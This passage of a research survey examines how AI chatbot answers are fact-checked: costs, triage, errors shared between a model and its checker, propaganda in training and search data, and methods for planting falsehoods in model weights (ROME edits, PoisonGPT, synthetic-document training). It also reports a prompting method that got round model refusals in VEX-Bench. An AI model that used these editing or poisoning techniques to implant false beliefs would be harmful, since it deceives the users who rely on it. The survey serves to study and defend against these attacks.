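| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

Checking an article costs from under 4 to 169 times as much as having a model write it. The ratio varies mostly because some models write so cheaply, while checking costs between 15 and 22 cents an article. Cheaper models will therefore raise the ratio unless checking gets cheaper too.

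Searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. The researchers estimated that cost by assuming 2.5 cents per search and working out the model's share from the length of its transcripts. At that price, the agent's search cost works out to between four and five searches per article. Searching separately for every claim would cost much more. A short biography contains 26 to 41 facts, so one search for each would cost between 65 cents and $1.03.

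If checking an answer cost 18 cents, the same as checking an article, a service that checked a million answers a day would pay nearly $180,000 a day. An auditor could check a random sample of 1,000 for about $180 and still get a usable estimate of the error rate. This is the main economic reason outsiders audit chatbots instead of filtering their answers. The cost could be lower, though, because chatbot answers are often shorter than news articles, and a company with its own search engine could pay far less than 2.5 cents a search.

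Human checkers cost even more. Crowd workers cost about 20 times as much as SAFE, and professional fact-checkers cost more than crowd workers. If a professional costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a claim, checking it costs $5, or 28 times the agent's cost for a whole article.

Filters also add delay. If each search takes a second and the model needs two seconds to read the results, five rounds of searching add 15 seconds. A checker can look up separate claims at the same time, unless it chooses each search based on the results of the last one. Chatbots normally display an answer as they write it, so a filter has to either hold the text back until the check is complete or let people read it and correct it afterwards.

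### Choosing what to check

Because nobody can afford to check everything, fact-checkers use triage: they decide quickly which claims deserve a full check. The same idea works for a chatbot. If a cheap screen costs $s$ per answer and sends a share $q$ of answers on to a full check that costs $C$, then

$$\text{average cost} = s + qC, \qquad \text{detection rate} = D_{\text{screen}} \times D_{\text{check}}$$

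Here $D_{\text{screen}}$ is the share of false answers that the screen passes to the full check, and $D_{\text{check}}$ is the share of those that the full check catches. Suppose the screen costs 0.1 cents per answer and passes on a tenth of all answers, including 70% of the false ones. If the full check costs 18 cents per answer and catches 80% of the false answers it receives, the average cost falls to 1.9 cents, but the detection rate falls to 56% because 30% of the false answers never reach the full check.

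VEX-Bench is mainly about how such a screen can go wrong. GPT-5.2 read each article without looking anything up and gave it five ratings from 1 to 5:

- how many specific, checkable claims it makes
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources look
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to check

Two people used the same method to rate 100 of the articles, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-5.2's, most strongly on how authoritative the sources looked.

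The overall VEX score multiplies the average of these ratings by how often a prompting method succeeds:

$$\text{VEX} = SR \times NR \times \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + D_5}{5}$$

$SR$ is the share of attempts that produce a usable article, $NR$ is the share that the model doesn't refuse, and the ratings $D_1$ to $D_5$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers plainly asked for an invented article, the ratings averaged 0.58, but models refused so often that the score was only 0.08. The most effective method for getting round refusals had an average rating of 0.70 and a score of 0.69. Most of the difference in score therefore came from refusals, and the articles that models wrote after a plain request were nearly as troublesome to check as those produced by the most effective method.

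The ratings are more useful for planning work than for finding falsehoods. Articles that looked expensive to check contained more claims that the agent couldn't settle, but how authoritative an article's sources looked was almost unrelated to whether its claims were supported. The invented articles often named real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside experts who don't exist. A screen that accepted articles with official-sounding sources would therefore miss many of the invented ones. A screen that prioritized alarming, official-looking articles would spend much of its budget on claims that no search can settle.

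With one prompting method, the agent found support for 82.7% of the claims in distorted rewrites of real news, only 13.6 percentage points less than in the original articles. Spot-checking one claim per rewritten article would therefore usually reveal nothing wrong.

For chatbot answers, the subject of the question may be a better guide to which answers to check. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists in the EBU and BBC audit found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The figure was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A company with a limited budget would do well to check fast-moving news before settled facts. It should still send a few randomly chosen answers to the full check, because otherwise it can't learn which errors the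 screen misses.

### Block, label or rewrite

When a checker flags an answer, the company running the chatbot has to decide what to do with it. Blocking it, as Amazon's filter does, is the safest choice if the answer is false and the most wasteful if it's true. In the earlier filter example, about two in three flagged answers were true, so blocking them all would make sense only if showing a false answer does at least twice as much harm as withholding a true one. That is plausible for drug doses but not for film trivia.

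Some checks label statements and let readers decide whether to trust them. In 2023 Google added a button to its chatbot, then called Bard, that looked up the answer's statements with Google Search. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Readers had to work out for themselves whether an orange statement was contradicted or just lacked evidence. Google paid for a check only when someone pressed the button, but people who had no reason to doubt a false answer were unlikely to press it.

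Rewriting gives the user a complete answer, but it can do the most damage when the flag is wrong, because it replaces a true statement with a false one and leaves no sign of the change. A language model also writes the new text, so that text needs checking too. A more cautious rewrite deletes the flagged claim or adds that the evidence is uncertain. That works well for a minor detail, but if the flagged claim was the answer to the question, deleting it has the same effect as blocking the response.

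## How independent is the checker from the model it checks?

Most automatic checks use one language model to judge another, and they fail when both models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement. An external checker doesn't read the internals of the model it checks, but it may still have learned the same falsehood, found the same bad web page or come from the same company.

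### Four kinds of independence

A checker can be independent of a model in its weights, its training data, its evidence and the organisation that runs it. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others, as some checks from earlier sections show:

| Check | Weights | Training data | Evidence | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model rereads its own answer | Same | Same | None | Same |
| OpenAI's o3 checks GPT-5's long answers | Different | Probably overlaps | Live web | Same |
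| Researchers use GPT-4.1-nano to check GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles | Different | Probably overlaps | Wikipedia, which GPT-5-mini had probably learned from | Different |
| Full Fact's annotators score chatbots | No model involved | No model involved | Benchmark answers | Different |

A model that rereads its own answer has no independence, even in a new conversation where it sees only the text.

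Different weights are the easiest kind of independence to get, because any other model has them. Training data is much harder to separate. Developers collect a lot of it from the same public web, and few publish exactly what they used, so outsiders usually can't tell how much training data two models share.

A checker can safely use the same source as the model as long as the source is right. If GPT-5-mini learned a date from Wikipedia and the checker confirms it there, the date is probably correct, but if Wikipedia has the wrong date, the checker will confirm the error.

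### How shared errors get through

The formula for false agreement uses only claims that are false. Let $p_1$ be the share of them that the model accepts as true. Let $p_2$ be the share that the checker accepts, which is one minus its detection rate. The correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. The share of false claims that both accept is

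$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. With a correlation of 0.25,

$$FA = 0.005 + 0.25 \times 0.300 \times 0.218 \approx 0.021$$

The table shows other correlations for the same two error rates.

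| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the model's errors that the checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 50% |

The last row is the limit because the model and the checker can't both accept more false claims than the checker accepts alone. At a correlation of 0.25, four times as many errors get through as would if the two were independent. That correlation is realistic, since it is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' yes-or-no answers.

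A checker that catches 95% of false claims in general may catch only 79% of those a particular model makes. This matters more for a filter, which would let through 21% of the model's false claims instead of 5%, than for an audit. If 5% of the model's claims are false and the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an auditor who corrects the results using the 95% figure will estimate an error rate of 4.1%, which is too low but not far off.

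Independence can also make up for a weaker checker. If a checker accepted 20% of false claims but its errors were unrelated to the model's, 2.0% of all claims would be false and undetected. That is slightly lower than the rate for the more accurate checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the model's.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common assumption that a checker from another model family will make different errors. They had 15 open models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, judge the same claims from five datasets without looking anything up. Some claims were about facts of the world, and others were judgements, such as whether a film review was positive. There were 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

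The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. They calculated the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the verdict from the model's activations.

With the main type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But false agreement was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest came from each model's error rate.

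Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is much better to measure how a checker does on a particular model's errors than to choose one by brand.

An external checker can't use probes, but probes didn't make errors more independent. After the researchers adjusted the yes-or-no answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers.

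Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

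The comparison with chance makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well. But that doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed much more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Models with different names and owners may therefore have more in common than outsiders can see.

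More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement on errors was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's best models could share more of their remaining mistakes than earlier ones did.

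Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as the answer key for grading the rest. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, which correctly answered questions that it got wrong. The researchers recommend calibrating error rates for each pair of model and judge against answers known to be right.

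Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. The standard formula for averaging $n$ measurements that have the same correlation $\rho$ shows how this can happen:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.25, nine judges provide as much evidence as three independent ones, and no panel can provide more than four independent judges would. Combining models from different companies, as systems such as GauntletScore do, probably helps somewhat, but agreement among three such models is still weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

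An auditor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, exactly one of the claims "The Eiffel Tower is taller than the Chrysler Building" and "The Eiffel Tower is shorter than the Chrysler Building" is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the auditor can be sure of at least six shared errors.

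This test can't detect the other four, because consistently wrong answers look the same as consistently right ones. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements on yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The test will probably miss more as models become more consistent.

### When a model checks its own answer

The clearest evidence that models favour their own mistakes comes from tests on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about images from five datasets, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

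To test whether the models were simply accepting nearly everything, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

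When a model answered a question about an image again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still made the same or a compatible mistake 79.0% of the time. A narrower test helped more. If the new answer differed from the original, the model identified a visible detail that would settle which was right, then looked for that detail in the image without being told either answer. An early version of this test caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

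These figures are probably worse than they would be for ordinary factual text. The models were small, and in a comparison by the same researchers, they accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more errors on medical questions than on general ones.

Larger models aren't necessarily safe to use to check their own output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgments were more often consistent with what they had produced also tended to repeat more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish why, but the result is a good reason not to treat this consistency as a sign of accuracy.

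Using a different model as the checker avoids this preference for a model's own errors. That may explain why Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families, while a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues found checkers from another family particularly effective. The models in Gorbett's study judged fixed claims that none of them had written, so a preference for their own answers couldn't have affected the results.

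A strong model's errors are harder to catch, even when the checker is a different model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a much smaller share of the wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. When the solutions came from strong models, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o, a stronger checker, sometimes helped no more than a small open model did.

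One likely reason is that a strong model no longer makes the obvious mistakes. The false-agreement formula gives the same result without that assumption. If the model in the earlier example improved to accept only 1% of false claims, and the correlation stayed at 0.25, the checker would pass 59% of the model's errors instead of 21%, although fewer false claims would get past both (0.6% instead of 2.1%).

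### Does looking things up solve the problem?

The models in these tests had no outside evidence, but external checkers usually have some. One could reply that a checker that reads a reliable page doesn't need to know the answer already, so it doesn't matter if it learned the same falsehood as the model.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) strongly supports the idea that outside evidence can correct errors a checker shares with the model it checks, provided the checker is given the relevant page directly. The study used about 50 outdated sports claims, a natural source of shared error because models trained around the same time will have learned the same old information. When the models had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a list of search results, Gemma-4-31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times out of 50 and gpt-oss-20b 11 times out of 47. When they were given the same page directly,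 Gemma did so 0 times out of 50 and gpt-oss once out of 50.

In all 14 of its failures, Gemma had access to the evidence but hadn't opened a single page. FaStfact, the checker described earlier, similarly accepts some claims from memory without searching, by design. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims even when it had the page to read. The failures weren't independent either. For seven of nine failure types, prompts that caused one model to fail with its own search tool were also more likely to cause failures in tests with fixed search results.

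Even a checker that reads the evidence may not base its verdict on it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tested this by removing evidence. A checker should then switch to "not enough information", but models often kept a definite verdict. The researchers also compared which of a model's neurons were active when it judged from evidence and when it judged from memory, and found an overlap of 73.3%. The overlap doesn't prove that memory decided the verdicts, since both tasks involve reading a claim and choosing a label, so the verdicts that models kept without evidence are a stronger sign that they relied on memory.

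A checker that relies on memory instead of the evidence can still score well on ordinary claims, because the two usually agree. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore proposes recording a checker's judgment of each claim before it sees any evidence, then testing it on cases where the evidence contradicts that judgment.

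A checker's own judgment of a claim can also affect the evidence it finds. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested a system that searches for real evidence using short imaginary fact-checks written by a Llama 3.1 model. The researchers told the model to write these in support of the claim, against it, or neutrally. About half of the evidence found with each version was unique to that version. The model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it judged false, which tilted the search against those claims. But the final verdicts stayed fairly stable, so a biased search doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

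Evidence breaks the correlation between the checker's errors and the model's when the checker opens a page that settles the claim and bases its verdict on that page. A system can make sure the checker sees a page by always searching and putting the passage in the prompt. An auditor can test whether the verdict follows the passage by swapping in passages that contradict the answer the checker gives without evidence. Neither precaution helps if the page is wrong.

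### When the evidence is false too

A false document on the public web can reach a model through its training data and a checker through its search engine. The two will then agree because they drew on the same document, even if they have different weights and owners.

Some of the best-documented cases involve state propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined the network's presence in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Earlier investigations had found the network in chatbots' search results.

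A page can be in the archive without a model having learned from it, because developers filter what they use. DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The archive had saved that article at least 17 times. But the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Even if a model can recite an article when prompted, it may not repeat the article's claims when answering a question.

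Models from several companies seem to have learned some of the same state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models given the first half of distinctive phrases from such media completed 3% to 10% of them correctly. One of the researchers repeated the test with newer models, which completed substantially more, according to Messing in *state media llm*.

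Waight and colleagues also trained an older open model further on these documents, which made its answers about China's government more favourable. The study shows a shared influence on models, but it doesn't measure how often they make factual errors, since a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

Chatbots that search the web can repeat false claims without having learned them. Auditors disagree about how often this happens. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that report for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper reports its own test of four chatbots, run in April 2025.

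In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested models from five companies on stories from a Russian front organisation under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, and Miller puts the number of answers at 3,000 in *AI Manipulation*. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, and generated their questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

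| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 answers to 13 prompts about known false claims | 5% supported the false claim |
| Nilsson-Julien, on the Demos audit | 50 stories from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% endorsed the outlet's claims or treated them as legitimate |
| Huo, on the NPR and NewsGuard test | 30 questions about 15 false stories, six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the story fully |
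| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage, 128 answers from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on questions about them |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the spread. The definitions also differ, because GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Those are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, still much higher than Greene and Shapiro's figure. Users asking ordinary questions will see such answers far less often than GDI's results suggest.

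Rare questions matter most for a checker, though. Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a data void. In the April 2025 test, nearly all of the 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to very specific questions that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Several chatbots supported false claims on the same prompts. The researchers took this as a sign that the chatbots had found the same poor sources, since different models are unlikely to generate the same false claim on their own.

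One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media had reported that it had, but according to GDI it hadn't, so there was no mainstream coverage. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. Claude repeated the Russian report but noted that it had found only Russian state media accounts and no independent confirmation.

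A fact-checker that searched for the same claim would probably find those same pages. If one supporting document is enough, as it is in MiniCheck, the claim passes. Requiring three documents wouldn't help, because a ministry statement and two state news agencies quoting it are one source. A careful checker has to examine where each page got its information, as Claude did here.

These audits show that products from competing companies can rely on the same bad evidence, and a checker that searches the open web is exposed to it too. The audits tested chatbots rather than checkers, so they don't measure how often a checker would have passed the false answers.

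Limiting the search to trusted sites is safer. A checker that reads only vetted sources, like the one Saeed and Razniewski built, would probably find nothing about Volnoye and return "not enough evidence", as it would for many true but obscure claims. Blocking known bad sites keeps more of the web available, but it didn't clearly help in a small test by GDI. Blocking 191 sites removed nearly all of them from Claude's search results, yet the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 and 13 times out of 34). A sample of 34 is too small to detect a modest effect, and the claims may also have spread to sites that weren't on the list.

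An influence shared by the model and the checker can also help the checker. Huo reports research finding that models do much better on false stories after fact-checkers' articles about them enter the training data. Publishing a correction can therefore help both the model and the checker.

### Can software spot the false documents?

A system could also screen documents before anyone relies on them. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a detector that looks for suspicious wording and formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents that don't resemble the rest. It also compares the documents with the answer. They altered some documents in four general ways and counted how many of the altered ones it caught:

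| Type of change | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Inserted instructions to the model | 100% |
| An added statement that contradicts the original | 53% |
| Subtle changes of meaning | 20% |
| One name or number swapped for another | 0% |

Each figure rests on only about 15 altered documents, so the true rate for swapped facts could be as high as 20%. The order still makes sense, because a document with the wrong date reads exactly like one with the right date. Giri and colleagues conclude that no amount of tuning this kind of detector will fix the problem, and that the detector needs outside knowledge, such as a database of facts.

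The detector's overall accuracy on swapped facts was still 85%, because 85 of the 100 test items were clean.

The detector did better on swapped facts in a collection of 40 rules for writing secure software, where it caught 58% of them, but it caught none of the subtle changes. Swapping a technical identifier or value made the document conflict with others in the collection. Reliable documents on the same subject can therefore expose a false one, but a data void contains few or no such documents.

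### Who runs the check

A separate organisation is free to choose the questions and publish bad results, but its checker's errors are no more independent if it uses the same model or search engine. OpenAI found, using its own grader, that GPT-5 made fewer errors than o3. That may well be right, but OpenAI also chose the questions and which results to release.

Companies' reactions to outside audits show why an auditor who wants to repeat a test should keep some questions private. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing no longer produced an AI summary for them. Google said that some of the answers in the test had already been updated. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but they don't show whether the products do better on similar ones.

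Companies also had reasonable objections. Google called NPR's questions rare and unrepresentative. OpenAI said Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

Outside auditors have interests too. Greene and Shapiro argue for more funding for tools like the one they built, and GDI tested blocklists as a remedy for the problem it measured. In the *Nature* study, two of the researchers disclosed financial interests in AI-related companies, and one took a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper. Readers can allow for these interests when auditors publish their questions, answers and evidence, because someone with different interests can then rescore the answers.

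## How do changes to a model's weights produce false answers?

Changes to a model's weights can make it give false answers from memory, without being misled by a source such as a false web page. People can plant a falsehood by editing the model, poisoning its training data, or training it further on invented documents. Ordinary further training and compression can also cause false answers by accident.

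### Editing a single fact

Anyone who wants to edit a fact in a model first has to find the weights that produce it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this for GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they scrambled the subject's name, so that the model usually lost the answer, and restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations just before the answer had a strong effect, as expected. Unexpectedly, so did restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Most of this second effect came from the feed-forward part of those layers, which processes each token separately.

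Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values, which are both lists of numbers. A key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and its value represents what the model associates with that subject. The layer's second weight matrix, $W$, turns keys into values. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then $WK \approx V$.

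Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that gives one key a new value and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is a single formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

- $k_*$ is the key of the subject that the editor wants to change.
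- $v_*$ is a value that makes the model give the new answer.
- $C = KK^T$ summarises the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- $\Lambda$ is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the new value and the one $W$ returned before.
- $T$ turns a column into a row, so the product of $\Lambda$ and that row is a matrix the same size as $W$.

The formula also explains why other facts mostly survive. Multiplying the edited matrix by some other subject's key, $k$, changes that subject's value by

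$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*) \times \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. The edited subject has an overlap of 1 and gets the whole change, while a key with an overlap of 0 gets none. A subject with an overlap of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the change, probably too little to alter the model's answer. The $C^{-1}$ helps keep the overlap small by discounting features that many keys share.

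An edit can affect similar subjects more than unrelated ones, so Meng and colleagues tested similar subjects in particular. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, for example, they ask the model about other things that are in Paris. GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer to the planted one on 78.1% of these questions before a ROME edit and 75.4% after it. When the researchers instead trained one layer on the false statement in the ordinary way, the figure fell to 40.4%. The ROME-edited model also preferred the planted answer on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts.

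An edit works in only one direction, though. Editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in another city doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark.

### Edited models on ordinary tests

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful language, which is unrelated to space history. A more relevant benchmark wouldn't have helped much, because one changed answer in 1,000 lowers a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest in the result, because their company was about to launch a product for proving where a model came from.

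In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted single falsehoods in Llama3-8b, a small open model, and measured its general ability before and after. The table shows average accuracy over five ROME edits, each made separately.

| Test | Before editing | After planting a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.40% | 61.12% |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 35.81% | 35.24% |
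| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60% | 99.56% |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.00% | 84.96% |

The mathematics score is surprisingly high for such a small model, so it deserves little weight. The other scores show very little damage. Using ROME to correct a model's mistakes lowered the BoolQ score slightly more than the harmful edits did, to 59.92%, so scores like these can't be used to tell a harmful edit from a repair. Chen and colleagues tested only single edits in small models, and many edits to one model might do visible harm.

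The edits didn't always work. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8b gave the planted answer to 90% of direct questions about common-sense falsehoods, such as vaccines containing microchips, and to 70% of reworded ones. For falsehoods in specialist vocabulary, the figures were 52% and 47%. These figures are lower than Meng and colleagues' partly because the model had to state the falsehood, whereas in the earlier test it only had to assign the falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

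In the largest of these demonstrations, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,025 false biomedical facts using the same kind of rank-one update. The paper describes the update as changing 1.1% of the model's weights. That is roughly the share of weights in one layer's matrix, so the figure reflects where the change was made, not how large it was. The models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text, stayed the same.

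The false facts persisted when Han and colleagues reworded the prompts or asked unrelated questions first. The edits also slightly affected what else the model wrote. After an edit claiming that aspirin treats cancer, the model's text about aspirin mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. In a separate test, the researchers planted falsehoods related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and Llama-3 8B changed its answer on 36.0% of them. That figure counts any change of answer, so it isn't the share of falsehoods the model adopted.

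### How deep does a planted belief go?

Han and colleagues concluded that the false facts had become part of the model's internal knowledge. Surviving a paraphrase is a fairly low bar for that. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher one. They call a planted belief deep if it behaves like a fact the model learned in ordinary training, and they test this in three ways:

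- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly? One planted falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the model stick to the fact under pressure? The researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns.
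- **Internal representation.** Do the model's activations for the planted statement look like those for true statements? A probe, or simple classifier, learned the difference between true and false statements, and the researchers then applied it to the planted ones.

They used 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
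| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some of the training data |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

For most tests, they planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Chen and colleagues used. They compared a persuasive prompt, which does not change the weights, with a newer editing method called AlphaEdit and with training on synthetic documents.

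AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It accepts only short statements that link a subject to an object, so the researchers had to split each invented story into single sentences. The edited model often learned one part or consequence of the story but not the rest. ROME's equation suggests that edits of this kind are shallow because they change what a layer returns for one key, which a question about burn injuries in bakeries may never produce. Prompting did better at first because the model used the false fact in its tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

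Training on synthetic documents starts with a description of a world in which the falsehood is true, including background and consequences. A language model turns this description into tens of thousands of documents, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions like the added web pages, the model brought up the planted fact too often in unrelated answers.

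Models trained this way usually applied the falsehood in tasks, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent of it. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model built for long reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens to reason, but none of their methods for lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

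The documents seem to work so well mainly because they are varied. Training on paraphrases of the same description gave shallower results than training on many kinds of document. The invented background also helps, because it settles questions that a bare false statement leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

The method fails most often on egregious falsehoods. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones planted in the same way. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful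 probe may be detecting something other than falsehood. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

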